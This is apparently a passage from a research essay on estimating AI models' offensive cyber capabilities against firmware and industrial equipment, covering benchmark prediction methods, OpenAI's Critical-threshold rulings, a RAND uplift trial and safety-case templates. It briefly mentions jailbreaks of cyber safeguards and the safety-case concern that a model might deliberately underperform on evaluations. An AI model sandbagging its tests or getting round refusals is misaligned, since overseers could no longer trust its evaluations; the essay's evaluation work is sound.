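Feedback is one difference, because a finding is harder to check when the program won't run on an ordinary computer. All 112 suspected Firefox bugs that Anthropic reported from Opus 4.6 were real, partly because standard software can automatically confirm that kind of error. The 71% for FIRMHIVE comes from a much weaker model and a different definition of a flaw, so the gap between the two figures isn't a reliable measure of how difficult firmware is.

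Access to hardware is the other large difference. The agent that Bajaj and colleagues used on firmware reported an encryption flaw that looked genuine in the code. When the researchers had it validate the finding, it found from the device's traffic that the suspect code wasn't active, and withdrew the claim. Without the device, the false alarm might have stayed on the list of discoveries.

An attacker can buy a home router as easily as a researcher can, so getting the hardware is a modest obstacle for consumer products. It is probably a bigger obstacle for equipment that is expensive or sold only to utilities. An evaluator could measure how much these conditions matter by giving a model the same firmware in three ways: as files alone, already running in a simulation, and on a real device with someone to operate it.

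## Predicting an untested benchmark from tested ones

Until someone tests the same models on matched firmware and mainstream tasks, most estimates of firmware skill have to rely on other benchmarks. There is a reasonable statistical case for this, because models that score well on one benchmark tend to score well on most others. Researchers have used this pattern to predict scores they had hidden, often to within a few percentage points. However, for the best-documented predictions, they used at least some scores from the benchmark they were predicting, and no such scores exist for an untested domain.

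### A few numbers per model

In *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024) collected the scores of 77 language models on standard tests of knowledge, common sense, mathematics and programming. They found that one underlying factor accounted for nearly 80% of the variation in scores, and three accounted for about 97%. The first factor was roughly a weighted average of all the tests, so it is reasonable to think of it as general ability.

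They used these factors to predict stronger models' scores on harder benchmarks. They reduced each model's scores to three numbers and fitted an S-shaped curve linking those numbers to the harder benchmark. Curves fitted only to much weaker models predicted GPT-4's scores well on two benchmarks for AI agents. That was encouraging, because agent tasks take many steps and look quite different from exam questions.

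But Ruan and colleagues fitted the curve to weaker models' scores on the agent benchmarks, so they showed how to predict a strong model's score in a domain where someone has already tested weak ones. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) describes a similar test on an "unseen" subtask, but that test still uses the lowest 80% of scores on the subtask to predict the rest.

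The most extensive recent work treats the problem as filling gaps in a table with a row for each model and a column for each benchmark. In *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval*, Zeng and Papailiopoulos (2026) assembled public scores for 84 models on 133 benchmarks, which filled 23% of the cells. When they hid half of each model's scores and predicted them from two underlying factors, the median error was 4.6 points. When two models' true scores on a benchmark differed by at least five points, the predictions ranked them correctly 92% of the time.

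The method works well for a newly released model, which is a row in this spreadsheet with a few scores filled in, but an untested domain is an empty column. Zeng and Papailiopoulos kept only benchmarks with scores from at least eight models, which removed 171 of the 304 in their cleaned data. Their prediction errors also grew when they deleted most of a benchmark's remaining scores or deleted the other benchmarks that correlated strongly with it.

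Removing all the other benchmarks in the same category had no detectable effect on prediction accuracy. This weakens the case for expecting a test of web hacking to predict a test of industrial hacking just because both are "cyber". The useful predictors were benchmarks whose scores had moved with those of the benchmark being predicted, whatever their subject, and identifying them requires some scores from the new domain.

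### How the Epoch Capabilities Index predicts a score

The research group Epoch AI uses an even simpler approach in its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which gives each model a single number. It borrows from educational testing, where examiners have to compare students who sat different papers. According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, a model's expected score on a benchmark is

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−slope × (capability − difficulty)))

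The equation gives each model a capability and each benchmark a difficulty and a slope. A model scores 50% when its capability equals the benchmark's difficulty, and the slope determines how quickly scores change around that point. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) introduced this version of the equation. Epoch has since changed how it estimates these values, but not the equation. It sets the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet has a capability of 130 and GPT-5 has 150.

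Here is an example with invented numbers. A model has a capability of 150. An office-network benchmark has a difficulty of 140 and an industrial benchmark has a difficulty of 170, both with a slope of 0.1. The expected scores are

office network: 1 / (1 + e^(−0.1 × 10)) = 73%

industrial: 1 / (1 + e^(−0.1 × (−20))) = 12%

Both calculations use the same model capability, so the whole gap comes from the benchmarks. Real cyber benchmarks can differ this much. In the data behind Epoch AI's cyber index, Mythos Preview scores close to the maximum on Cybench and CyberGym, but it completed only 29% of runs on CyScenarioBench, which requires carrying out attacks from start to finish.

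### The missing difficulty and slope

Now suppose nobody has built the industrial benchmark. The model's capability is still 150, because that estimate comes from other tests. But those tests contain no information about the difficulty or slope of the industrial one, and the expected score depends heavily on both:

| Difficulty of the untested benchmark | Slope 0.05 | Slope 0.1 | Slope 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
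| 130 | 73% | 88% | 98% |
| 150 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 170 | 27% | 12% | 2% |

Testing the model on a hundred more mainstream benchmarks would make the figure of 150 more precise but wouldn't change the table. Epoch's own calculation also starts without information about a benchmark's difficulty, so it treats a very wide range of difficulties as equally likely until it has scores from that benchmark. It starts with slightly more information about slopes, because other benchmarks show how much they usually vary.

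Slopes vary considerably between benchmarks. Epoch AI gives WeirdML and ARC-AGI the same difficulty but slopes of 0.08 and 0.21. A model needs about 35 points of extra capability to go from 20% to 80% on WeirdML, and about 13 on ARC-AGI. In May 2026, Epoch AI equated a gap of 8 points with about four months of progress. At that pace, the climb would take roughly a year and a half on WeirdML and half a year on ARC-AGI. A regulator who sees the best model score 20% on a new industrial test would need to know which benchmark the test resembles to estimate how soon models will reach 80%.

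A single score isn't enough to determine both the difficulty and the slope of the new test. Suppose the model with a capability of 150 scores 12% on it. That fits a difficulty of 160 with a slope of 0.2, 170 with 0.1, or 190 with 0.05. For a later model with a capability of 170, these combinations predict scores of 88%, 50% and 27%. A score from a second model would identify the right combination if the formula holds, the two models differ enough in capability, and neither score is too close to 0% or 100%.

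Scores of zero are much less useful, because any sufficiently high difficulty is consistent with them. Ho and colleagues suspect they overestimated the difficulty of their newest benchmarks because few models had done well on them. An evaluator whose industrial test has produced only failures could easily make the same mistake and expect the first success later than it will come.

### Asking people how hard the domain is

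Without scores on a benchmark, an evaluator might ask engineers to estimate its difficulty, as AISI asks them to estimate completion times for many cyber tasks. But a task's difficulty for people can be quite different from its difficulty for models.

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) compared human and model accuracy on simple questions about logic, counting, pictures and everyday reasoning. Across 19 types of question, the two had a correlation of −0.64, so models tended to do worse on the types that people did better on. People made the most mistakes on logical deduction, which models almost always got right. Counting objects in pictures was easy for people but among the types that models did worst on.

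Some of this may come from how the team chose the questions, since each one had to make at least one model fail. In areas where models are strong, that probably meant writing trickier questions, which would be harder for people too. The exam also doesn't test hacking, and 73% of the wrong answers came from misreading images. In AISI's cyber tests, by contrast, tasks that take people longer tend to need more tokens. Expert estimates are probably better than nothing for cyber tasks, but the exam results are a good reason not to treat them as measurements.

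It also shows how much similar-looking tasks can differ in difficulty. Each question had four versions that were meant to be equally hard. In one set, 15 of the 18 models failed the same version at least once, for a total of 78 failures in 108 runs. The other three versions had 11 failures in total. A model's failure on one version was only a weak sign that it would fail the others. Difficulty varied similarly between industrial controllers in *PLCBench*, so even a correct estimate of a domain's average difficulty could be badly wrong for a particular device.

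The size of a gap between models also depends on what counts as success. The top five models answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on a single try, but averaged 86% when they had to get all four versions right on four tries each. Claude Opus 5.5 trailed GPT-6.2 Astra by 6.6 points on the first measure and 29.4 on the second. The first measure matters more if an attacker can retry freely; otherwise the second does.

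### How closely benchmarks agree

Epoch AI measured how similarly different benchmarks rank models and found a median correlation of 0.79 between benchmarks in the same category and 0.68 between benchmarks in different categories. The small drop is fairly good evidence that capability transfers across categories. Still, one benchmark's ranking typically accounts for less than half (0.68² ≈ 0.46) of the variation in the ranking on a benchmark from another category.

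These correlations probably overstate how well capability transfers between domains, because newer models are better than older ones at nearly everything. Rankings are likely to agree less among a few leading models with similar overall ability. Even when rankings agree, they don't determine a model's score on the untested benchmark. If every model scored a tenth as much on a firmware benchmark as on a browser benchmark, the correlation would be perfect, but no one could tell from the browser scores alone that the best model, which scored 90% there, would score 9% on firmware.

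A single capability number also misses some differences between developers. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* removes general capability from the scores and names the largest remaining pattern after Anthropic's models, which tend to be better at coding, and worse at vision and mathematics, than their overall level would suggest. In Zeng and Papailiopoulos's data, CyberGym is among the benchmarks that load most strongly on the second factor, in the same direction as competition mathematics and web search. A general score would therefore miss part of what separates models on CyberGym.

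Specialised models are a bigger problem for anyone worried about misuse. Epoch AI's *FAQ* warns that such a model may get a low ECI score despite being very capable in its own field. A model trained mainly on industrial protocols could look harmless based on its general score.

### Agreement within cybersecurity

There is less evidence specific to cybersecurity. The benchmarks in Epoch's cyber index cover capture-the-flag tasks, web applications, browser and operating system flaws, smart contracts and simulated networks. None is devoted to firmware, and the only industrial test on the list is AISI's Cooling Tower. Nobody appears to have published a study in which every model's scores on one cyber benchmark were hidden and then predicted from scores on the others.

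Mythos Preview may have improved less at finding software flaws than at exploiting them, although the two skills sound almost the same. Most of Epoch AI's cyber benchmarks measure exploit development, which means turning a known flaw into a working attack, and the model was clearly a large step forward at that. Epoch found it much less clear how far the model had improved at finding flaws. Participating companies reported many more serious flaws after its release, but they had also received up to $100 million in credits to search for them. In curl, a heavily audited piece of open-source software, the model found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms, though earlier AI tools may already have found curl's other flaws. If it is hard to infer a model's skill at finding flaws from its skill at exploiting them within mainstream software, it is presumably harder to infer either skill for a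 motor drive.

AISI's July 2026 comparison of open-weight and closed models also had mixed results. On narrow cyber tasks, GLM-5.2 performed about as well as the best closed models released four months earlier, which matches the average lag Epoch AI found on its general index. On AISI's cyber ranges, however, GLM-5.2 was level with a model almost seven months older. A prediction based on the general index would have been accurate for the narrow tasks but somewhat too high for the ranges. AISI treats the range comparison as weaker evidence because it has only a few ranges. It also warns against inferring other capabilities from its cyber results.

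Keppler and colleagues found a steeper drop within security knowledge on the written exams in *CyberCertBench*. The best models had near-perfect scores on general computer security, but no model scored above 62.4% on questions about configuring one vendor's products. Claude Sonnet 4.5 also did worse than the older Claude 3.5 Sonnet on the formal industrial standard, the opposite of what a general capability score would predict. These models are old now, but the same kind of reversal may have happened in practical work. GLM-5.2 reproduced more firmware flaws than GPT-5.5 in ReproBench, though luck could explain that.

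### Similar growth in cyber and software

Growth rates are some of the better evidence for transfer. In February 2026, AISI estimated that the time horizon of leading models on its narrow cyber tasks, measured in human working time, had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024, or grown about 5.9-fold a year. Using METR's results, it estimated a doubling time of 4.2 months for software engineering, or about 7.2-fold growth a year. The Decoder reports that Lyptus Research found a doubling time of 5.7 months since 2024 on a separate set of 291 cyber tasks, which is about 4.3-fold growth a year.

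The AISI estimate stays between 4.1 and 5.0 months no matter which single model is left out. It has changed more over time, and was 8 months in November 2025.

Cyber and software capabilities may also have started to improve at different rates. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 were both well above AISI's cyber trend, and AISI couldn't tell whether this was a one-off or the start of a faster trend. Adding Mythos Preview to the software data shortened the software doubling time only slightly, from 4.2 months to 4.0. The comparison is rough because the newest models were close to the limit of what AISI's cyber tasks could measure.

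Finding and exploiting flaws involves a lot of reading and writing code, so cyber and software tasks are closely related. If coding skill drives performance on both, we would expect similar growth in the two. This similarity is weaker evidence about work that depends on physical equipment or proprietary protocols.

Even if capability grows at the same rate in both domains, a prediction also needs a starting level for the untested one. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that models' time horizon on industrial tasks is one-eighth of their horizon on ordinary cyber tasks, and that both double every 4.7 months. Industrial skill is then three doublings behind, or about 14 months. If the fraction is one-half, the lag is only 4.7 months. The published trends give some support for assuming equal growth, but they provide no evidence for either fraction.

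### Single steps and whole attacks

Predicting harm often requires a further inference, from what a model can do to what a person can do with it. AISI commissioned RAND to study this in a randomised trial. In *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks*, Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues (2026) gave 157 people cybersecurity challenges between September 2025 and January 2026. Half of the participants had access to AI models. The challenges formed three attack chains, each a series of questions leading to a complete attack.

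AI access mostly made no statistically significant difference to whether people finished a whole chain, but the results on individual questions were more favourable to AI. Novices gained most on the first questions in each chain, and Aguirre and colleagues think the models gave them some basic skills and the motivation to continue. Someone who tested only those early questions would have overestimated how much AI helped people complete attacks.

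The lack of significant gains is only weak evidence that AI was useless, because almost nobody finished the harder chains with or without it. When both groups score near zero, a trial can't show much difference between them, just as a benchmark that every model fails can't show which model is better. On the easiest chain, where there was more room for a difference, AI access raised completion by 18 percentage points among novices and 5 among people with technical backgrounds. Novices who finished a challenge were also 2.2 times as fast with AI, but that result wasn't statistically significant.

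Refusals also held people back. Half of the participants with AI access had a model refuse a request, and 40% of those participants needed three or more follow-ups. The gains therefore depended on the models' safeguards as well as their capability, and participants might have gained more from models without safeguards.

The trial tested only models from 2025, including GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. They are far behind the models that completed AISI's ranges in 2026, and novices did better with AI agents in RAND's later work. The trial is therefore a poor guide to how much a current model would help. A new trial would be most informative if it included some chains that a fair number of people could finish without AI and some that hardly anyone could.

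## OpenAI's Critical threshold, April to September 2026

Developers usually have to classify a model before anyone has run the ideal test. Between April and September 2026, OpenAI took three public positions on whether its models had reached Critical, its highest level of cyber capability. It put GPT-5.5 below Critical on 23 April, said on 7 August that it couldn't rule out Critical capability in an unreleased model called Astra, and announced on 1 September that Astra had reached the threshold. Each time, it had to draw a conclusion about "many" systems from results on a few kinds of software.

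### What counts as Critical

The threshold comes from OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the company's policy on capabilities that could cause severe harm. OpenAI gives two conditions in the GPT-5.5 card, and a model that meets either one is Critical:

- Without human help, it can find and build working zero-day attacks, at every level of severity, against "many hardened real-world critical systems".
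- It can "devise and execute end-to-end novel strategies for cyberattacks against hardened targets", with only a high-level goal to work from.

A hardened system is one with extra protections against attack. The definition sets no number for "many" and doesn't list the critical systems. Readers could take "critical" to mean power stations and hospitals, or any software that huge numbers of people depend on.

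The word "hardened" also leaves out some dangerous cases. An old controller may be critical to a town's water supply without being hardened, so a model that could disrupt hundreds of them wouldn't necessarily meet either condition. In *PLCBench*, GPT-5.5 met the objective in 38 of 48 runs on real industrial controllers, four months after OpenAI had put it below Critical. The two findings are compatible because *PLCBench* didn't require the model to find new flaws in hardened systems.

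### April: GPT-5.5 below Critical

OpenAI rated GPT-5.5 as High, the level below Critical, after running four kinds of tests itself. The first was a set of public, professional-level capture-the-flag tasks, which were so easy for GPT-5.5 that they were no longer informative. The second was CVE-Bench, where OpenAI ran 34 of the 40 web-application tasks and left out the other six because of technical problems. GPT-5.5 did slightly better on these than earlier models.

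The third was a group of 15 cyber range scenarios. A model passed a scenario if it succeeded at least once in 16 trials, and GPT-5.5 passed 14. This scoring is generous, because a model that succeeds exactly once could have a true success rate as low as 0.3%. GPT-5.5 failed the remaining scenario all 16 times, but its true success rate there could still be as high as 17%. The passes are good evidence that GPT-5.5 can complete those 14 scenarios, but not that it can do so reliably.

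None of the 15 descriptions mentions industrial equipment or firmware, though a few of the names could suggest otherwise. "Coffee Roasters" involves a web application and an office network, with no roasting machines, and "Printer Queue" concerns the information in a failed print job. Despite its name, CVE-Bench's "operational-monitoring systems" category contains only web applications. The only industrial result in the card was GPT-5.5's failure on AISI's range.

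The fourth test, VulnLMP, was the most relevant to the first condition. OpenAI had GPT-5.5 look for new flaws in widely used, hardened software, including browsers, for days. The model had the source code and could follow many lines of investigation at once. It found credible flaws and in some cases got partial control of a program, but never produced a complete working attack. OpenAI thought the model's main weakness was judgement, such as deciding which leads deserved more work. OpenAI didn't publish how many software projects the test included.

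OpenAI's reasoning about the second condition was weaker. GPT-5.5's range results looked strong, but OpenAI argued that the model's trouble with new flaws in other tests showed it couldn't yet devise and carry out novel attacks on hardened targets. But an attack strategy can be new without relying on a new flaw. AISI builds its ranges around common weaknesses such as unpatched software and reused passwords, and an attacker could combine those in an original way. Poor performance at finding zero-days is therefore some evidence about the second condition, but not conclusive evidence.

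OpenAI also described its results as a lower bound, because better prompting, longer runs or other scaffolds might reveal more. Two paragraphs earlier, it had written that GPT-5.5 "does not have the capability" in the first condition. A lower bound supports only the weaker claim that OpenAI found no sign of the capability with the methods it used.

### August: "cannot rule out"

On 7 August, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced, without giving scores, that early test results and expert assessments of Astra were strong enough that the company could not rule out Critical capability. OpenAI had reached this view the night before, after a few days of evaluations.

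OpenAI acted without waiting for a firmer answer, using measures that didn't depend on which systems Astra could attack. It introduced isolated test environments and tighter limits on network access, paused any internal work with Astra that didn't meet the new security requirements, and began monitoring every use of Astra as an agent.

"Cannot rule out" is a statement about the evidence, and it can justify a precaution even when the model probably lacks the capability. Let p be the chance that the model is Critical, C the cost of the safeguards, and H the harm they would prevent if it is. The safeguards are worth having when

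p × H > C, or p > C / H

If the harm would be 50 times the cost of the safeguards, a 2% chance that the model is Critical is enough to justify applying them. A developer who put that chance at 10% would have good reason to apply the safeguards but not to tell the public that the model was Critical.

But the phrase can't be enough by itself to justify the strongest safeguards. No developer has tested every kind of system, so every model would then need them. OpenAI's further reason in August was that Astra had done unusually well on the tests it was given.

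It's less clear that OpenAI had held GPT-5.5 to the same standard. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-5.6 Sol Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* describes GPT-5.6 Sol, the successor to GPT-5.5, as only slightly stronger at offensive work, yet the newer model found and exploited serious zero-days in several real systems. OpenAI rated both models High. Irregular didn't describe those systems as hardened, so GPT-5.5's April rating may well have been right. Still, GPT-5.5 was probably closer to the Critical threshold than the words "does not have the capability" suggest.

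### September: Astra at Critical

OpenAI reached a firm conclusion 25 days later. Its *Path to Astra* (2026) cites Astra's perfect score on ExploitBench, a benchmark in which models turn known flaws in a browser's JavaScript engine into working attacks. OpenAI suspected that Astra had seen some of those flaws in training, so it built a new version from 20 more recent flaws. Astra did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol on this version as well, and found and used two zero-days.

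The most important evidence came from two targets, a hardened browser and a hardened operating system. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published two days later, describes how the company tested Astra on them. OpenAI's experts could supervise Astra for safety and check its results, but could not give it ideas or steer its research. Astra had the source code, standard research tools and up to 64 subagents, which are copies of a model that work on parts of a job.

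Astra produced a working attack on the browser after 29 hours. The experts then found that this copy of the browser lacked some of the protections in the public release, so they asked Astra to adapt the attack, which it did in another 12 hours. Astra took no more than 12 hours to gain full control of the operating system from an ordinary user's account.

OpenAI's plain-language summary of the threshold is slightly looser than the definition. It refers to "many well-protected systems", omitting both the word "critical" and the requirement about all severity levels. A browser and an operating system clearly fit the summary, but whether they also count as "critical systems" depends on what OpenAI meant the phrase to include.

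### Comparing the two inferences

In April, OpenAI inferred from GPT-5.5's failures on some hardened software that the model couldn't attack many hardened systems. In September, it inferred from two successes that Astra could. The September inference is better supported, mainly because it is much easier to show that a model can attack many hardened systems than to show that it can't.

Suppose, since OpenAI didn't publish the number, that GPT-5.5 had failed on five software projects. If those five were a random sample of hardened systems, the 95% upper limit on the share it could attack would be 45%, which is certainly many. Even 100 failures would leave a limit of 3%, or 30 systems in every thousand. For Astra, two successes on two randomly chosen targets would give a lower limit of

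0.05^(1/2) ≈ 22%

and 22% of all hardened systems is many too. OpenAI didn't choose its targets at random in either case, so these figures only illustrate the difference.

The September figure also depends on how many targets OpenAI tried. The card describes the software as "including" a browser and an operating system, so there may have been other targets where Astra failed. If Astra succeeded on two of ten targets, the lower limit would be about 4%.

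The choice of targets probably favours the positive inference as well. Browsers and operating systems get a lot of attention from attackers and defenders, so a model that can defeat their protections has a fair chance against a less well-defended product. Even if it fails on a browser, it might still succeed against the weaker product.

However, people can misjudge which targets are difficult. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports results on FrontierCyber, a set of 226 challenges on current software and hardware that Irregular had sorted by expected difficulty. GPT-5.6 Sol solved 14% of the Easy challenges, 15% of the Medium ones and 17% of the Hard ones. Astra solved 63%, 30% and 39%, respectively. Neither model solved any of the seven Elite challenges, but the labels were otherwise a poor guide to what either model would find difficult.

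Irregular also saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, which seems to count against OpenAI's classification, since that depends on hardened systems. But the two companies may have meant different things by "hardened". They may also have allowed different amounts of effort. OpenAI let Astra work on the browser for 41 hours in total, while Irregular's post gives no time limit. Seven failures are also too few to contradict OpenAI's result, because a model that could solve up to 35% of similar challenges could plausibly fail all seven.

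The April inference has better support than a count of failures alone. OpenAI had identified a particular step at which GPT-5.5 kept failing, which was turning a promising flaw into a complete attack. Most hardened targets require that step, so the failure was likely to recur on software that OpenAI hadn't tested. But better tools or a larger token budget can sometimes remove such a weakness, as specialised tools did for Qwen3.5 in the substation tests.

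Neither inference extends easily to industrial equipment or to firmware with private source code. Astra had the source code of both its targets and could run unlimited copies of them. Someone attacking an industrial controller may have neither advantage. A model this capable is probably dangerous there too, but its successes against two mainstream targets don't show how dangerous it is.

### Whether later tests widened the coverage

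Between the two classifications, OpenAI replaced most of its tests. It retired the capture-the-flag tasks and CVE-Bench because models had become too good at them, and replaced VulnLMP with new benchmarks and the expert-led tests. GPT-5.5 and Astra therefore didn't face the same examination. The OpenAI card does compare Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol:

| Test | Targets | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
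| SRE-Bench | 262 compiled programs, including firmware | 68.7% | 99.2% |
| Sandbox Bench | 22 components like those in OpenAI's own systems | 1 of 22 | 10 of 22 |
| FrontierCyber | Real software and hardware | 34 of 226 | 86 of 226 |
| CyScenarioBench | Long, multi-step attack scenarios | 6 of 10 | 9 of 10 |

SRE-Bench is the clearest step towards testing firmware. It compiles 19 private programs in different ways to make 262 versions, and a model has to work out how each one operates without the source code. Given four tries at each, Astra fully solved all but about two, so it must have solved nearly all the firmware versions unless there were very few of them. OpenAI didn't publish that number. The test also measures only whether a model understands the code, and a model that understands a device's firmware may still be unable to attack the device.

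Astra's successes on FrontierCyber, which includes hardware, involved browsers, mobile phones and cloud databases. On one up-to-date phone, Astra found a flaw that let an app change text messages it should only have been able to read. This adds to the evidence on consumer devices, but neither OpenAI nor Irregular gave a separate score for firmware or named any industrial equipment among the targets.

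In the card, OpenAI lists three catastrophic scenarios, one of which is the disruption of industrial control systems, operational technology (OT) or other critical infrastructure. OpenAI says it assesses whether Astra would make each scenario cheaper or easier, but none of the published capability tests has an industrial target. The case for concern about industrial plants therefore depends on Astra's capabilities against mainstream software transferring to industrial systems.

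OpenAI released two more models in November. Mowshowitz (2026) quotes the company's finding that both meet the Critical threshold in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) separates the evaluations that informed this rating from "additional informational assessments". If a future industrial test were placed in the second group, its result might be public without affecting the rating.

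The strongest later evidence concerns the second condition. GPT-6 Astra solved AISI's Zero Energy range, which *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes as an enterprise network whose design had been through a security review. Solving it comes much closer to "novel strategies" against "hardened targets" than anything OpenAI had published in September.

GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs, which gives a lower limit of 78% on its success rate against that network. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) notes that a setup error gave the model a head start and that no security team was watching. The range extended testing from software products to well-defended organisations, but not to industrial equipment.

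### What a general threshold settles

Once a model is over a general threshold, its developer can apply strong safeguards without a separate finding for each domain. OpenAI trained Astra to refuse harmful cyber requests, monitors its conversations, and restricts large-scale vulnerability research to approved users. These safeguards concern what a person is trying to do, so they should cover requests about pump controllers as well as browsers.

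To judge the severity of a jailbreak (a prompt that gets around a model's refusals), OpenAI measured whether the model could still do well on ExploitBench, which consists entirely of flaws in one JavaScript engine. Four outside companies found no jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria. This is good evidence that the safeguards work against requests for browser attacks. They might be less reliable when a request uses the vocabulary of industrial engineering, and OpenAI published no separate result for such requests.

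Decisions about who gets access also depend on how capable Astra is in each domain. Fortune (2026) reported that only a handful of partners would get Astra's most advanced cyber capabilities at first. Under Daybreak Blue, OpenAI's programme for approved defenders, Astra completed 92% of tasks that involved building a demonstration attack, compared with 2.4% under the standard safeguards. If Astra is as good with industrial controllers as with browsers, controller manufacturers have a strong claim to early access. If it is much worse with controllers, giving those places to other defenders might do more good. OpenAI's November announcement of a model for security work, *GPT‑6 Cyber*, has a section on defending critical infrastructure, so the company evidently has such users in mind.

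Operators need more specific information than a rating. After the Zero Energy results, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre told organisations to reassess their resilience (Constantin, 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*). That is sensible advice for a water company, which has an office network to protect. But the company also has to decide how much to spend on protecting that network and how much on the controllers behind it. That depends partly on what a model could do after reaching the controllers, and a Critical rating based on browsers, operating systems and office networks is little help in judging that.

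The choice of test domain matters most for models just below the threshold, because the rating determines their safeguards. On 22 September, OpenAI rated two cheaper models, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, as High and gave them the same safeguards as their GPT-5.6 predecessors rather than the stronger set it had built for Astra. If one of them were unusually good at attacking industrial equipment, tests on mainstream software might not reveal it. An industrial test could hardly have raised Astra's rating any further, but for a model like GPT-6 Sol it could provide a reason to add safeguards that the mainstream results alone wouldn't justify.

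## Safety cases that argue a model lacks a capability

OpenAI made an inability argument when it put GPT-5.5 below its Critical threshold in April 2026. It argued that the model was too weak for the worst cyberattacks and so didn't need the safeguards for a Critical model. Developers make this kind of argument whenever they release a model because it did badly on dangerous-capability tests, but they usually don't write out the steps. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (2024), by Goemans, Buhl and colleagues at AISI and the Centre for the Governance of AI, sets out the steps for cyber risk. The template concerns a hypothetical model and contains no test results. Goemans, Buhl and colleagues call it a proof of concept and warn that some of its claims might be false for a real system.

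### From the top claim to the test results

The safety case template by Goemans and colleagues starts from one broad claim and replaces it with narrower ones until evidence can support each directly. Some steps split a claim into parts, such as dividing "no unacceptable cyber risk" into a list of particular risks, which requires the list to be complete. Other steps replace a claim about the world with one about a test, such as replacing "bad at finding flaws" with "failed a test of finding flaws". These steps work only if the test resembles the real activity. Goemans and colleagues treat both conditions as claims that need their own support. They also list defeaters, which are reasons a claim might be false despite the evidence.

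The top claim is that deploying the model poses no unacceptable cyber risk. Someone else has to decide what is unacceptable, after weighing the model's benefits. Goemans and colleagues stated this claim in words rather than numbers because they think nobody can yet reliably evaluate a numerical risk threshold for frontier AI.

The next step divides cyberattacks into conventional ones, which use techniques that people already observe and understand, and novel ones. Nobody can test for an attack that nobody has thought of, so for novel attacks the developer has to monitor the model's use after release, revise the safety case if something new appears, and be able to take the model offline quickly. The two defeaters here are that harm might come faster than the developer can react and that a developer has strong reasons not to withdraw a product.

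For conventional attacks, the developer lists risk models, each combining an attacker, a way of doing harm and a target. In the template's main example, the AI system helps a "technical non-expert" find and exploit flaws in critical national infrastructure. This attacker might be a data analyst or engineer who knows little about security and has up to $1,000 and several weeks. The developer has to show that the system can't raise this person's performance to that of a "cybersecurity apprentice", who has one to three years of professional experience.

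A developer can't test a novice's ability to attack a real power station, so the next step replaces the risk model with proxy tasks. The example uses two sets of capture-the-flag tasks, one for finding flaws and one for exploiting them. Each set has score thresholds that correspond to different kinds of attacker. Ideally, the thresholds come from experiments in which people attempt the tasks with only internet search to help them.

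The developer then chooses evaluation settings, in which the model can work alone, work with occasional human help, or assist people in a trial that measures how much it helps them. Tests of the model alone matter even for weak attackers, because someone with a few technical skills could build an agent that achieves more than they would by chatting with the model.

The lowest level of the safety case consists of the results for each setting. The developer also needs evidence that the evaluators made no serious errors and elicited the model's abilities well enough, and that the model wasn't deliberately underperforming.

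### A risk model missing from the list

If a developer never lists attacks on industrial equipment as a risk, it needs no proxy tasks for them and records no failures. The safety case could still have good evidence for every claim. This omission affects only the claim that the developer chose the right risk models. Goemans and colleagues suggest supporting that claim with risk modelling by authoritative outsiders or an external review. They note that governments keep some attack methods secret, and suggest working with national cybersecurity authorities.

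The provisions for novel attacks don't fill this gap, because attacks are classed as conventional or novel by technique. An attack on a water plant that uses familiar techniques counts as conventional. The two categories cover every attack by definition, but a list of familiar techniques can still leave out a kind of target. Monitoring after release might reveal the omission, though perhaps only after someone had been harmed.

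The template requires developers to test at least the "easiest" risk models, meaning those that need the least sophisticated capabilities, because an AI model that fails at these will probably fail at harder ones. If attacking a plant always took more skill than attacking an office, this rule would justify testing only attacks on the office.

Inferring that a model can't attack industrial systems because it fails against office networks requires knowing which is harder for the model, and people's expectations are an unreliable guide to that. On Irregular's FrontierCyber challenges, GPT-6 Astra solved more of those labelled Hard than of those labelled Medium. The order of difficulty also has to hold for the easiest industrial targets, since attackers can choose what to attack. Industrial attacks may well be harder on average, but an old controller with no protection could still be easier to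 attack than a well-defended office network. Once a model succeeds against office networks, this inference no longer supports any conclusion about industrial systems.

### A proxy task that represents something else

Listing an industrial risk in a safety case isn't enough if the proxy tasks measure a different skill. The template's example has this problem. Its definition of critical national infrastructure covers energy, water, transport, health and telecommunications, while its exploitation tasks include "web-based and OS-level attacks". None of the listed tasks mentions industrial equipment. The tasks might represent an attack on a hospital's office network quite well but an attack on a pump controller badly.

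Goemans and colleagues consider proxy tasks adequate only if a model's failure to reach the threshold implies that the risk model is of no concern. That implication could hold because the tasks resemble the steps of a real attack, or because scores on them strongly predict success at those steps. Developers could support it with experiments, expert opinion, or tests of how accurately people forecast a model's results in conditions they haven't seen. A good record of forecasting results on industrial equipment would be valuable, but building one requires some test results from that equipment.

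Even an industrial proxy can fail the condition. Results in *PLCBench* differed greatly between controllers. An evaluator who used one of the harder controllers as the proxy for industrial equipment could have found fairly clear evidence that a model lacked the capability, even though the model communicated easily with the others.

One defeater in the template is that evaluators may have an incentive to choose tasks the model does badly on, perhaps because of commercial pressure to release it. In an untested domain, even evaluators without that incentive can end up using a poor proxy because industrial tests are expensive.

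A poor proxy may mislead readers more than a missing risk model does. A water company can at least notice when a safety case never mentions industrial equipment. But if the safety case relies on a poor proxy to conclude that a model can't help novices attack critical infrastructure, the company will reasonably assume that someone tested equipment such as pumps.

### The April Cooling Tower result in the template

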